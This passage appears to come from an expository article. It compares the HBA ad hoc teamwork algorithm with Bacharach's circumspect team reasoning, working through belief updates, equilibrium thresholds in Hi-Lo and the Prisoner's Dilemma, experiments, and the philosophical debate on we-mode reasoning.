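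Responding only to the most likely type can give a lower expected payoff than best responding to the whole belief. Suppose an agent in Hi-Lo thinks that its partner is always-low with probability 0.6 and always-high with probability 0.4. The best response to the most likely type is low, which has an expected payoff of 0.6. HBA would choose high, which has an expected payoff of 0.8.

### Two ways to update the belief

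The usual likelihood is the product of the probabilities that a type gave to each of the partner's actions, which produces the *product posterior*. Consider a repeated Hi-Lo game in which the partner is either *always-high* or *random*, choosing each option with probability 1/2. The agent starts with an even prior, and the partner then chooses high three times in a row:

| Highs observed | Posterior for always-high | Probability of high next | Value of high | Value of low | Agent's action |
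|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.25 | high |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 0.17 | high |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.10 | high |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.89 | 0.06 | high |

Each observed high doubles the odds that the partner is always-high, because that type always chooses high and a random partner does so only half the time. The values in the table are for the next round only. Looking further ahead wouldn't change the agent's action, because neither type reacts to what the agent does and the agent sees the partner's choice whatever it does itself.

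The observations improve the agent's predictions but don't change its action, because high is the best response to both types. The agent would have earned just as much without learning.

If the partner chose low even once, the product for always-high would become zero and stay zero. This is correct if the partner's type is fixed, but Albrecht and colleagues show that it can cause problems if the type changes. In their example, one type always takes action A, another always takes action B, and each round the partner is equally likely to be either. Once the partner has taken both actions, both products are zero. The posterior is then zero divided by zero, so HBA can't make a prediction.

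The *sum posterior* avoids this by adding the probabilities instead of multiplying them. In the same example, the sum for each type is the number of rounds in which the partner took that type's action, so the posterior approaches the correct value of 1/2 for each. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had already used a sum that gives recent actions more weight, to let HBA respond faster when a partner changes type.

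However, the sum posterior can fail when the type is fixed. Albrecht and colleagues consider a partner who always takes action A, and an agent that also considers a random type. The same problem arises in the table. After n highs, the sum is n for always-high and n/2 for random, so the posterior for always-high is 2/3 after one round and still 2/3 after a thousand. The agent keeps expecting high with probability 5/6, although the partner always chooses it. This doesn't affect the agent's choice in Hi-Lo, but it would in a game where the best response changed when the probability of high passed, say, 0.9.

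Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior converges to the correct distribution if *average overlap* and *average stochasticity* both fall to zero over time. Average overlap measures the extent to which different types predict the same actions, and average stochasticity measures how random the types are. In the example where the sum posterior fails, average overlap stays at 0.75 and average stochasticity at 0.5. The researchers recommend choosing types with little overlap in any case, because types that behave alike add computation without adding much information.

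With several partners, the sum posterior can also miss correlations between their types. If two partners never have the same type but each is equally likely to have either of two types, the sum posterior gives all four combinations a probability of 1/4. Albrecht and colleagues propose a *correlated posterior*, which holds a belief over combinations of types and can learn that two of the four never occur, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players.

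### Correct predictions without knowing the type

Albrecht and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem for the product posterior, extending a 1993 result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. The theorem assumes that the partner's type is fixed and among those hypothesised, and that every hypothesised type has a positive prior. The agent's predictions of future play then become arbitrarily accurate. For any ε > 0, there is a time after which the true probability of every possible continuation is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the probability HBA gives it.

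The theorem doesn't guarantee that HBA will discover the partner's type. Albrecht and colleagues give an example with actions C and D, in which the partner chooses C whenever the agent chose C in the previous round. If the agent chose D, the partner switches to D forever with probability λ, which is 0.1 for one type and 0.5 for the other. Suppose the agent starts with an even prior, chooses D once, and the partner switches immediately. The posterior for the second type rises to 5/6 and stays there because both types now choose D in every round, so the agent predicts the partner's actions perfectly but never becomes certain of its type.

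In that example, the uncertainty no longer matters once the partner has switched, but in the Hi-Lo game with the copier, it can lower the agent's payoff. If the agent looks only three rounds ahead, it chooses low in every round, and so does the partner, whichever type they are. The agent's predictions are always correct and its posterior stays at 1/2. If the partner is a copier, the agent gets 1 per round when it could get 2. The theorem covers only predictions about what will happen given how the agent actually plays, not about what would happen if it played differently.

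Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had earlier argued that HBA would be optimally efficient against a broad class of fixed types, because it would eventually know its partners' types. The later result undermines this argument, since HBA can predict correctly without knowing the types. All of this assumes that the true type is in the set HBA considers, which is often false in practice.

### Foraging with unfamiliar partners

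Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA on *level-based foraging*, a simulated task in which players move around a grid and collect food. Each player and each item of food has a level. Players next to an item can load it only if their levels add up to at least the item's level, so some items require cooperation. A player who loads an item gets a payoff equal to the item's level, and loses 0.01 on any step without loading.

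In the main test, three players had to collect eight items on a 10 × 10 grid. HBA had four types, each a simple rule for choosing which item to go to, such as the closest visible one. The actual partners either followed these rules with a more limited view of the grid or used one of two learning algorithms. Each partner also had a 20% chance of being "defective", which meant switching to a random type every 10 to 30 steps. So none of HBA's types was exactly right.

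Albrecht and Ramamoorthy compared HBA with three algorithms that learn without types, using 1,000 runs for each. They measured efficiency as the average payoff per step in completed tasks. HBA was more than twice as efficient as the alternatives with the product posterior, and more than three times as efficient with the weighted sum. It completed about 83% of the tasks, while the alternatives completed 73 to 75%. Six people who each played all 1,000 runs completed every task, and they were more efficient than even a version of HBA that always knew the partners' types. The researchers attribute this partly to people's much greater ability to plan.

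HBA had a large advantage in this comparison because it began with four nearly correct descriptions of its partners, while the other algorithms had to learn during the run how their partners behaved. The results are good evidence that roughly correct types are useful, but we can't tell from them how HBA would compare with another algorithm given the same information.

### Games against people

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also tested HBA on 427 visitors to a Royal Society science exhibition in London in 2012. Of these, 186 played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and 241 played Rock-Paper-Scissors. The visitors were 9 to 72 years old, with an average age of about 17. Each visitor played one 20-round match against HBA and another against an algorithm that learned how often the visitor took each action. The order was random, and visitors didn't know which opponent was which.

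In the Prisoner's Dilemma, HBA looked up to ten rounds ahead and considered five types, including *always cooperate* and *tit-for-tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last action. HBA earned about as much on average as the alternative, but the visitor and the algorithm together earned significantly more when the algorithm was HBA. Both players cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds in over 28% of the matches with HBA and in none of the matches with the alternative.

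HBA was maximizing its own payoff here, not the team's. It cooperated because it predicted that many visitors would reward cooperation later. In a one-shot game, it would always defect. The choice of types probably also encouraged cooperation, since none of the five always defected.

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, HBA looked only one round ahead. The two algorithms again had about the same average payoff, but HBA won 53.7% of its matches and the alternative won 44.0%. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute HBA's higher win rate to how quickly it detected that a visitor had changed strategy. They used a weighted sum posterior that depended on only about the last six rounds. According to this posterior, visitors changed type every 2.5 rounds on average in Rock-Paper-Scissors and every five rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

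These figures may overstate how often people changed strategy. HBA could classify a visitor who followed a single strategy outside the set as switching between several strategies in it. Albrecht also acknowledges that the experiment didn't always follow the protocols of behavioural economics and was "perhaps somewhat unprincipled in this regard".

### How much the prior matters

Albrecht and colleagues tested whether a good prior matters for an agent that can identify its partner in a few rounds. They used 78 repeated two-player, two-action games in which each player ranked the four outcomes from 1 to 4. They gave HBA ten types, always including the true one when the partner was of a fixed type, and compared ten ways of setting the prior. HBA played each game ten times against each of three kinds of partner. One kind was a randomly generated type, which played for 100 rounds. The other two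 were learning algorithms that tried to predict HBA's actions, and these played for 10,000 rounds.

HBA often identified the true type after three to five rounds, and usually within 20. Even so, the prior could have a statistically significant, though fairly small, effect on payoffs long afterwards. In the three plotted examples, the average payoffs under the ten priors differ by less than 0.2.

They attribute this to the prior's effect on the agent's first actions, which the partner adapts to. In Hi-Lo, for example, suppose the partner best responds to how often the agent has chosen each option. If the agent starts with low, the partner will choose low next, and an agent that looks one round ahead will keep choosing low even if it knows exactly how the partner works. If the agent starts with high, both players can settle on high.

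An agent can recover from a bad start by planning further ahead. After one low choice, an agent that looks three rounds ahead will see that choosing high lowers its payoff by 1 now but will lead the partner to choose high in the next round. Albrecht and colleagues found cases like this, where the prior mattered less when the agent planned further ahead.

They also found cases in which it mattered more, because a short-sighted agent may not notice the differences between types. If the partner is either the always-low type or the copier, an agent that looks one round ahead starts with low whatever its prior. An agent that looks five rounds ahead starts with high if the copier's prior probability is above 0.4 and with low if it is below.

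Some priors had consistent effects across the games. The *utility prior* favours types against which HBA could earn a lot, and tended to raise HBA's own payoff. The *Stackelberg prior* favours types that would themselves earn a lot if HBA responded optimally, and tended to raise the partner's payoff and the total. A prior that favoured a random half of the types was not consistently better or worse than an even prior, so the benefits of the other two didn't come merely from concentrating on fewer types.

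Albrecht and colleagues compare this to optimism under uncertainty. The agent begins as if it had met a good partner, which pays off if it's right, and it quickly corrects itself otherwise. The optimism can be extreme. The utility prior gives each type a probability proportional to the tenth power of what the agent could earn against it, which they calculate over five rounds. In Hi-Lo the agent could earn 10 with an always-high partner and 5 with a random one, so the prior odds in favour of always-high would be 1,024 to 1, however rare such partners really were.

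## Where the two methods agree and where they differ

HBA starts from a prior over types of partner, and circumspect team reasoning starts from ω, the probability that a player is a team member. Each then maximises an expected payoff. Bacharach's method is equivalent to HBA with two types for some kinds of partner but not for others, and the difference comes from a single premise.

### The argument that they are the same

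Take a single round with one partner, and let the HBA agent's payoff be the team payoff U. No published source seems to set out the argument for identity, but it would go like this:

1. Whether a partner team reasons is that partner's type.
2. Each type fixes how the partner behaves.
3. Both methods choose the action with the highest expected U, given the probabilities of the types.

Therefore both methods choose the same action.

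Most of the parts do match:

| Circumspect team reasoning | HBA |
|---|---|
| Reliability ω | Prior probability of a "team member" type |
| 1 − ω | Prior probability of a "non-member" type |
| What non-members do | Action probabilities of the non-member type |
| Team payoff U | The agent's payoff function |
| The reasoner's part in the protocol | The agent's action |
| The protocol as a whole | Nothing |
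| T-conditional common knowledge | Nothing |

ω does not quite match the prior, because ω also applies to the reasoner, whereas an HBA agent knows its own type and needs a prior only over the partner's. The payoffs cause no difficulty, because a designer can give an HBA agent any payoff function.

The last two rows have no entry in the right-hand column. HBA produces an action for one agent, not a list of actions for both players. It doesn't need common knowledge either, because its beliefs are private. Albrecht and colleagues don't assume that the other agents reason about types or share the agent's prior. A defender of the argument could say that neither gap matters, because if a partner's type already determines what the partner will do, the agent only has to work out its own action, and a protocol would add nothing.

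### What a team member will do

That defence relies on premise 2, which is false for team members. In HBA, a type is a complete behaviour, and "non-member" can easily be a type in this sense. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, it means a partner who always defects. But "team member" means only a partner who wants to maximise U and will do their part in the best protocol. It doesn't specify which protocol is best, which is what the circumspect reasoner is trying to find out. A programmer who wants to add team members to HBA's list of types has to decide what they do before HBA can start.

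Albrecht and colleagues designed the method this way deliberately. They object to equilibrium solutions partly because these prescribe behaviour for every player, "whereas we control only a single agent". They also point out that Harsanyi originally defined a type as setting both a player's payoffs and strategy. Bacharach's types set only the payoffs, and HBA relies on the strategy.

To see the difference this makes, suppose that ω is 1/4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programmer could enter team members as partners who cooperate or as partners who defect. The agent's expected U is then:

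| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Members cooperate** | 1.125 | 0.875 |
| **Members defect** | 0.5 | 1 |

HBA cooperates if the programmer has entered the first behaviour and defects if the programmer has entered the second. The probability that the partner is a member is 1/4 in both cases, and everything else in the left-hand column of the earlier table is also the same. A circumspect team reasoner doesn't have this choice of inputs. At ω = 1/4, joint cooperation has an expected team payoff of 0.9375 and joint defection has 1, so members should defect.

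Making the team member type a reasoner too, with its own beliefs about the agent, doesn't avoid the problem. Albrecht and colleagues mention a family of models with such members, called interactive partially observable Markov decision processes. A program can nest beliefs only so many times, so the programmer still has to specify how the member at the bottom behaves. In the table above, the best response is always to do what members do. Every reasoner above the bottom member therefore cooperates or defects as it does, and the extra layers of reasoning don't test the programmer's assumption about its behaviour.

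### Unreliable team interactions

Bacharach's 1999 model, the unreliable team interaction, allows an exact comparison of the two methods. As before, a player's type is the team the player acts for. In Pacuit and Roy's notation, Ω is the common prior over combinations of types, and vₖ is the payoff function of team k. Players may also receive signals about their circumstances, but these signals don't matter here.

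If α stands for all the teams' protocols together, the expected payoff of team k is

EVₖ(α) = Σ over t of Ω(t) × vₖ(the actions that α gives to players whose types are t)

The sum runs over every combination of types t, including those in which nobody acts for team k. The two games used here each have three teams: Player 1 alone, Player 2 alone, and the pair.

Pacuit and Roy then turn this model into an ordinary Bayesian game. The players, actions, types and prior stay the same, and a player who acted for team k still wants to maximize vₖ. But each player now chooses only their own action, by best response. A player who does this for team k is called a *benefactor* of team k. In a Bayesian equilibrium, every type of every player best responds to what the others do.

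An HBA agent with U as its payoff is a benefactor of the pair. In a single round, it takes the partner's behaviour as given and maximises expected U, exactly as a benefactor does. Bacharach's paper and Pacuit and Roy's slides are older than HBA, so applying their results to it is an inference, but this match makes it a fairly safe one.

### Every team equilibrium is an equilibrium among benefactors

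The main result is that for every equilibrium of an unreliable team interaction, there is a Bayesian equilibrium among benefactors in which everyone acts as they do in the team equilibrium. Pacuit and Roy sketch a proof.

Suppose the protocols are in equilibrium, so no team can do better by changing its own. Changing the action of just one member of team k can't raise the team's expected payoff, because the team could have made that change itself. The change matters only if that player turns out to act for team k, so the resulting change in EVₖ is the probability that they do, multiplied by the change in vₖ that the player would expect on learning that they do. Since this product isn't positive, the expected change isn't either. A player who acts for team k therefore can't do better than follow the protocol, given what everyone else does. The same is true of every player and every type, so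 the protocols form a Bayesian equilibrium.

The converse is false, because a team can change several actions at once and a benefactor can change only one. Here are the expected team payoffs of the protocols in the Prisoner's Dilemma at ω = 1/4, with non-members defecting:

| | Player 2's part: cooperate | Player 2's part: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's part: cooperate** | 0.9375 | 0.875 |
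| **Player 1's part: defect** | 0.875 | 1 |

This is another Hi-Lo-type game, in which the pair does best if both parts are "defect". Starting from joint cooperation, changing one part lowers the team's expected payoff by 0.0625, while changing both raises it by the same amount. (A benefactor who knows they are a member expects to lose 0.25 by defecting, and a quarter of this is 0.0625, as the proof requires.) Two benefactors who expect each other to cooperate will therefore keep cooperating, although the team would do better on average if they both defected.

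Pacuit and Roy conclude that benefactors "have no way to exclude this sub-optimal equilibrium" and that team reasoning is what is missing. In their example, they say, joint cooperation is an equilibrium among benefactors once ω reaches 1/6, but a team equilibrium only once ω reaches 1/3. However, the payoffs in the slides make cooperating better for the team whatever the partner does, so benefactors and team members would both cooperate at every ω. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here does give 1/6 and 1/3, so the example works once the payoffs are corrected.

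Pacuit and Roy add that a team equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a different game, in which each team is a single player whose possible actions are its protocols. Circumspect team reasoning is therefore a form of best response, but the pair responds to the non-members, whereas in HBA one agent responds to everyone else.

### Two games, four thresholds

A benefactor in the Prisoner's Dilemma who expects members to cooperate should cooperate when ω is above 1/6. This is the same as the threshold for p in the first section, because the probability that the partner cooperates is ω. The protocol's threshold is higher, at 1/3.

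The two methods can differ in Hi-Lo when non-members always choose low. A benefactor who expects members to choose high expects 2ω from high and 1 − ω from low, so high is better when ω is above 1/3. For the team, a protocol of choosing high is better than one of choosing low only when ω is above 2/3. At ω = 0.5, the benefactor expects 1 from high and 0.5 from low, and so chooses high. But the expected team payoff is 0.75 if the protocol has members choose high, and a certain 1 if it has them choose low.

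In both games, the protocol's threshold is exactly twice the benefactor's. The slides don't explain why, but we can see the reason by starting with everyone defecting and working out how U changes when members switch to cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, U falls from 1 to 0.5 if one player switches alone. If both switch, two drops of 0.5 would bring U to 0, but U is actually 3, so switching together adds 3 to what the separate drops would give.

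When a team considers changing its protocol, each player will switch with probability ω. The expected cost is 2 × 0.5 × ω, and the expected bonus is 3ω², because both players must be members to earn it. The change is worthwhile if 3ω is more than 1. If a benefactor assumes that a partner who is a member has already switched, then switching has a cost of 0.5 and earns a bonus of 3 with probability ω. This is worthwhile if 3ω is more than 0.5. The benefactor counts the whole bonus but only half the cost, because they treat the partner's half as already incurred. In Hi-Lo, each player's cost is 1 and the bonus is again 3, so ω must be more than 2/3 for the team and more than 1/3 for the benefactor.

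Gold and Sugden's schema assumes that the players' types are independent, but the factor of two doesn't depend on this assumption. If members tend to meet other members, we only have to replace ω in both thresholds with the probability that the partner is a member given that the reasoner is one.

Part of the difference depends on how we evaluate a protocol. Leaving out the cases in which the reasoner isn't a member lowers the protocol's threshold to 1/5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as before, and to 1/2 in Hi-Lo.

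| When should a member cooperate, or choose high? | Prisoner's Dilemma | Hi-Lo, non-members choose low |
|---|---|---|
| Benefactor who expects members to do so | ω above 1/6 | ω above 1/3 |
| Protocol, counting only cases where the reasoner is a member | ω above 1/5 | ω above 1/2 |
| Protocol, counting all cases | ω above 1/3 | ω above 2/3 |
| Benefactor who expects members not to do so | never | never |

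At ω = 1/4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, someone who already knows they are a member expects 1.125 from joint cooperation and 1 from joint defection. They would be right to prefer joint cooperation if only their own encounters mattered. So a critic who rejects Bacharach's way of counting can reject this example too.

But the critic can't reject every example. At ω = 0.18, a benefactor who expects members to cooperate gets 0.95 from cooperating and 0.91 from defecting, so they cooperate, but they would get 1 if members defected. The benefactors are therefore in the worse equilibrium on either way of counting. The same is true in Hi-Lo at ω = 0.4, where benefactors expect 0.8 from high and 0.6 from low, but would be certain of 1 if members chose low.

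### The more expensive mistake

Pacuit and Roy concentrate on benefactors who cooperate too readily, but this mistake reduces the team's payoff very little. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation is an equilibrium that the team should avoid when ω is between 1/6 and 1/3, yet it lowers the team's payoff by at most about 0.08 compared with joint defection.

The last row of the table shows a worse problem: a benefactor who expects members to defect will also defect, even when ω is 1. At ω = 0.8, joint cooperation gives an expected team payoff of 2.12, so benefactors stuck in joint defection lose 1.12. In Hi-Lo with the same ω, the protocol of choosing high is worth 1.32 and choosing low is worth 1. This is the original Hi-Lo puzzle, and HBA avoids it only if the behaviour specified for the team member type happens to be right.

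HBA agrees with the protocol in both games if we assume that team members pick at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner then cooperates with probability ω/2, which is above the benefactor's threshold of 1/6 exactly when ω is above 1/3. In Hi-Lo, if non-members choose low, the partner chooses high with probability ω/2, which is above the threshold of 1/3 exactly when ω is above 2/3.

Averaging over a random partner works because each game has two players, two actions and symmetric payoffs. A protocol in which only Player 1 cooperates is worth the same as one in which only Player 2 does, so these two cancel out and the agent compares only joint cooperation with joint defection. With more than two actions, averaging can fail. In Schelling's card game, it would lead the agent to take a ten, while team reasoners take the nine.

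The assumption is also false, since team members don't pick at random. An agent that used it in a repeated game would be slow to recognise a team member who always cooperated. Still, it may explain why it is hard to tell in simple experiments whether people are team reasoning or best responding to a partner they expect to be unsophisticated. In symmetric games with two options, both explanations predict the same choice for any value of ω.

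### We-mode and pro-group I-mode

Philosophers have a parallel debate about whether team reasoners differ from individuals who care about a group. Raimo Tuomela distinguished between thinking in the *we-mode*, as a member of a group, and in the *I-mode*, as a private individual. Someone in the *pro-group I-mode* reasons as an individual but wants what is best for the group. Eric Pacuit and Olivier Roy illustrate the difference with their own work. Roy would think "we write the paper together" in the we-mode, and "I write the paper with Eric" in the pro-group I-mode.

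*Planning in the We-mode* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2017) describes people in the we-mode as choosing their actions "as if they were mere body parts of a larger intentional agent". A benefactor and an HBA agent with U as its payoff are both in the pro-group I-mode.

Hakli, Miller and Tuomela (2010), in *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning*, argue that Bacharach's mathematical results support Tuomela's view that the we-mode can't be reduced to the I-mode. The failure of the converse is good evidence for this. If we-mode reasoning were the same as pro-group I-mode reasoning, the two would have the same equilibria, and they don't. Hakli and colleagues also think that both Bacharach's theory and standard game theory neglect the stage before a decision, when group members share information. This is a fair criticism of ω in particular, because two people who could talk beforehand might not need a probability.

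The result assumes that benefactors and team members have the same payoff, U, so the reduction may succeed if individuals can have other preferences. Duijf (2017), in *Beyond team-directed reasoning*, shows that team reasoning recommends the same actions as a certain kind of I-mode intention, and concludes that an important part of we-mode reasoning reduces to I-mode reasoning with certain preferences. Most theorists of team reasoning deny that changing the payoffs could credibly explain its recommendations. *Cooperation fairness and team reasoning* calls this view the "incompatibility claim".

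The word "credible" is important because a designer who already knows what team reasoning recommends can choose payoffs to fit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an engineer could make an HBA agent defect at ω = 1/4, whatever it expected of members, by giving it a large enough penalty for cooperating. But the engineer would have to do the team reasoning for the agent, first working out the best protocol to know whether the penalty was needed, and then removing it when ω rose above 1/3.

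Duijf also argues that pro-group intentions sometimes succeed where team reasoning fails. Simple team reasoning, for example, fails in Hi-Lo when one player is sure to choose low and the other knows this. If the other player is a benefactor, they choose low and both players get 1, but a simple team reasoner does their part in (high, high) and both get nothing. Circumspect team reasoning avoids this failure by taking account of what non-members do. Duijf proposes a third kind of intention, the *participatory* intention, and proves that it guarantees a best group action whenever either of the others does.

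In *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*, Petersson (2017) accepts the difference between benefactors and team reasoners but doubts that Tuomela's theory captures it. Gold and Sugden call the switch from "I" to "we" an *agency transformation* and treat the change in payoffs as part of it. Petersson contrasts this with Michael Bratman's account of shared intention, in which each person intends "that we J", where J is a joint activity such as painting a house. The intention is about the group, but each person still decides from an individual point of view. Petersson thinks such people would be benefactors and would have no solution to Hi-Lo. He argues that Tuomela's explicit definitions of the we-mode also leave out the group's point of view, even though Tuomela relies on it when applying them.

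Petersson's distinction fits HBA well. Replacing the agent's private payoff with U puts the team into the agent's objective, but the algorithm still selects the best of the agent's own actions, so the point of view is still the individual agent's.

Miller (2023), in *Joint actions*, is more sceptical about whether anyone can draw a satisfactory line between the we-mode and the pro-group I-mode. If nobody can, the wider contrast between we-mode and I-mode is also in doubt, because the pro-group I-mode is a form of the I-mode. Bacharach's model provides at least one clear line, whatever we think of the psychology. A team chooses among protocols while a benefactor chooses among actions, and at some values of ω they behave differently.

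According to *Solving Collective Action Problems*, the two kinds of reasoning often give the same result, especially when the group needs every person's contribution to achieve something. They differ more often in cases such as voting, where the group can succeed without any particular person. But in Hi-Lo and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the thresholds differ by a factor of two even though the best outcome requires both players' contributions. When every contribution is necessary, a benefactor is willing to contribute if the others will, but may still not know whether they will.

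Hakli and Mäkelä report Paul Weirich's objection that team reasoning can be irrational because it can require people to act in ways that don't maximise their own expected utility. Whether this is right depends on what a person's utility is. If it is the individual payoff, a team member who cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not maximising it. If it is U, the theorem answers the objection, because every member's part in an equilibrium protocol is a best response to the rest of the protocol. Team reasoning therefore never requires a member to choose an action that is worse for the team, given what the others are doing.

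Hakli and Mäkelä reply differently, by comparing team reasoning with planning. Someone who follows a long-term plan chooses today's action because it belongs to the best plan, and someone who team reasons chooses their own action because it belongs to the best combination. They suggest that if planning is rational, it is hard to see why team reasoning shouldn't be. HBA plans in this way but doesn't team reason. When it looks several rounds ahead, it works out its own later actions along with the current one, so they are perfectly coordinated, but it predicts the partner's actions from the list of types.

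### When the two methods agree

The two methods choose the same action if the partner's policy is fixed, meaning that it doesn't depend on which protocol would be best. A partner with a fixed policy can still react to what happens. The copier from the previous section repeats the agent's last choice in Hi-Lo, but its policy is fixed because a programmer could write the rule down in advance. With such a partner, only the reasoner has a choice to make, so a protocol is a single action and the best protocol is the best response. In this case, Premise 2 is therefore true and the argument for identity is sound.

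The two methods also agree when cooperating is better for the team whatever the partner does, because the agent then doesn't have to predict what members will do. Petersson describes a Prisoner's Dilemma like this, in which even a lone cooperator raises the total payoff, and calls the benefactors' version "the team benefactor's delight". The payoffs printed in Pacuit and Roy's slides are another example.

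If neither condition holds, HBA can still agree with circumspect team reasoning as long as its team member type follows the best protocol. At ω = 1/4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both this type and HBA would defect. At ω = 0.4 the type would cooperate, and so would HBA, since 0.4 is above 1/6. The theorem guarantees this agreement for every ω at which one protocol is uniquely best. But someone must first find that protocol and change the type's behaviour whenever ω crosses a threshold, so HBA only confirms that the agent should do its part.

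The methods can differ when the partner reasons the same way as the agent. Suppose two copies of an HBA agent play Hi-Lo repeatedly, and each gives a probability of 0.9 to the partner being a team member. Their designer has seen mostly low choices in the past and has modelled both members and non-members as always choosing low. Both agents therefore choose low in every round and get 1 each. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because neither type would react to a high choice. Each agent's predictions are always correct, and its posterior stays at 0.9 because both types behave identically. Two circumspect team reasoners with the same ω, who also expected non-members to choose low, would choose high in the first round and get 2 each.

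If only one player were an HBA agent and the other were a circumspect team reasoner, the team reasoner would choose high at ω = 0.9 without waiting to see what the agent did. An agent whose types included this behaviour would soon recognise it, and its best response would also be high. An HBA agent can therefore coordinate with team reasoners without using team reasoning itself. Two HBA agents can also reach the better outcome, but only if their types or early actions happen to lead them to choose high.

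## Estimating the chance that a partner team reasons

For Bacharach, ω depends on how readily a game brings the concept "we" to mind, and team members sense its value. An agent that works with strangers could instead treat ω as unknown and estimate it from what people do. It might estimate the share of team members in the population or the probability that a particular partner is one. In either case, observing an action helps only if members and non-members would take it with different probabilities.

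### What one action reveals

The *likelihood ratio* of an action is the probability that a team member would take it, divided by the probability that a non-member would. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the partner is a member by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 changes nothing. Suppose that the agent starts with ω at 0.4, and that anyone who intends a particular action succeeds in taking it 95% of the time:

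| Action observed | What non-members are like | Likelihood ratio | New probability that the partner is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in Hi-Lo | They pick at random | 1.9 | 0.56 |
| High in Hi-Lo | They expect others to choose high | 1 | 0.40 |
| Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma | They maximise their own payoff | 19 | 0.93 |
| Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma | They are benefactors who expect cooperation | 1 | 0.40 |

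A high choice in Hi-Lo is weak evidence of team reasoning because so many kinds of player would make it. In Bardsley's early experiment, 54 of 56 students (about 96%) chose high. If members always choose high and non-members do so with probability r, we can infer only that ω + (1 − ω)r is about 0.96. Perhaps 96% of the students were team reasoners and the rest chose low, or perhaps none were and r was 0.96. In statistical terms, ω isn't *identifiable* from these data. Testing more students would make the 96% figure more precise but wouldn't narrow the range for ω.

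Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is much better evidence, as long as non-members care only about their own payoffs. If non-members all defect and members all cooperate, ω is the cooperation rate. But cooperation doesn't distinguish a team member from a benefactor. When ω is between 1/6 and 1/3, cooperation is evidence against team reasoning, because benefactors who expect cooperation will cooperate and team members will defect.

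The game also has to be one-shot. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player may cooperate now to get cooperation later, as HBA did with visitors to the science exhibition. An agent would learn more about whether its partner team reasons from how the partner treats someone the partner will never meet again.

### Why a low estimate can last

Suppose all members believe that ω is 0.2. This is below the Prisoner's Dilemma threshold of 1/3, so they defect, and so do non-members. The likelihood ratio of a defection is therefore 1, so the estimate stays at 0.2 however many rounds they play. If ω is really 0.8, joint cooperation would give an expected team payoff of 2.12 instead of 1, but members cannot learn this from the defections they observe.

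Members might not learn anything from an unexpected act of cooperation either. If they assume that the whole team shares their estimate, they expect other members to defect, so they have to treat the cooperation as a slip, which a non-member is just as likely to make. They can learn from it only if they allow that some members might have a higher estimate.

Bad luck can also lead a team into this position. Suppose members see a shared record of how strangers have played, and think the share of team members is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1. The average is 0.3, which is below the threshold, but they should still begin by cooperating. Joint cooperation is worth 1.25 if the share is 0.5 and 0.93 if it is 0.1, for an average of 1.09.

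Suppose the first three strangers all defect. The probability that the share is 0.5 falls to about 0.15, and the expected value of joint cooperation falls to 0.98, so members switch to defecting. If the share really is 0.5, this had a one in eight chance of happening. From then on everyone defects, the record gains no more evidence about ω, and the team loses 0.25 in every round. By contrast, members who are too optimistic keep cooperating, so they keep getting evidence that can correct them.

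A team that looked ahead would keep cooperating for a while, since another round of cooperation loses only about 0.02 and could reveal that the share is 0.5. HBA looks ahead in this way when it tests whether a partner is a copier. But a single team member can't run this test, because the other members will defect whatever that member does, so the test has to be part of the protocol.

Evidence about ω could also come from a different game. In Pacuit and Roy's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the lone cooperator gets 0 instead of −3, members cooperate at every ω and selfish players still defect. So watching strangers play it would reveal ω whatever members believed beforehand, but only for that game.

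### Learning ω from payoffs

In *Simulation of Group Agency*, Noichl and Marx (2023) let simulated agents adjust ω by trial and error. They placed 100 agents on a grid, where each agent played only its immediate neighbours. The games were Hi-Lo, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, in which two players do best by hunting a stag together but each can play safe by hunting alone. Noichl and Marx varied the mixture of games and the share of team reasoners. The other agents were "classical" players, who defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and randomised in the other two games.

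Each team reasoner tuned its own ω by *Bayesian optimisation*, a method for finding a good setting in few trials. The agent built a statistical model of how its payoff depended on ω, usually from its last 12 steps. At each step it either tried a new value or used the one that looked best so far. Agents didn't know which neighbour they had just played, which limited their ability to use strategies like tit-for-tat.

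A single Hi-Lo payoff can give an agent inconclusive evidence about its partner's identity. Noichl and Marx chose this method partly because they think it gives none, since a classical agent could have produced any payoff by chance. But in the Hi-Lo game used here, the randomising equilibrium has each player choose high with probability 1/3. If classical agents play this way and team members always choose high, a high choice triples the odds that the partner is a team member.

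In the simulation, ω works more like a setting for how much risk an agent takes on other people than an estimate of the share of team reasoners. Any ω above 1/3 leads to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so values of 0.4 and 0.9 earn the same payoffs in that game against the same partners. Noichl and Marx acknowledge that their agents may prefer "inexact but productive" values to accurate ones. One advantage is that an agent with a low ω sometimes tries a higher one, which can free it from excessive pessimism if enough of its neighbours are cooperating at the time.

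Team reasoners in Noichl and Marx's model start choosing high in Hi-Lo at an ω of 0.5, compared with the 2/3 calculated earlier for non-members who always choose low. The model's non-members randomise instead, and Noichl and Marx explain that below 0.5 the chance of meeting one is too high.

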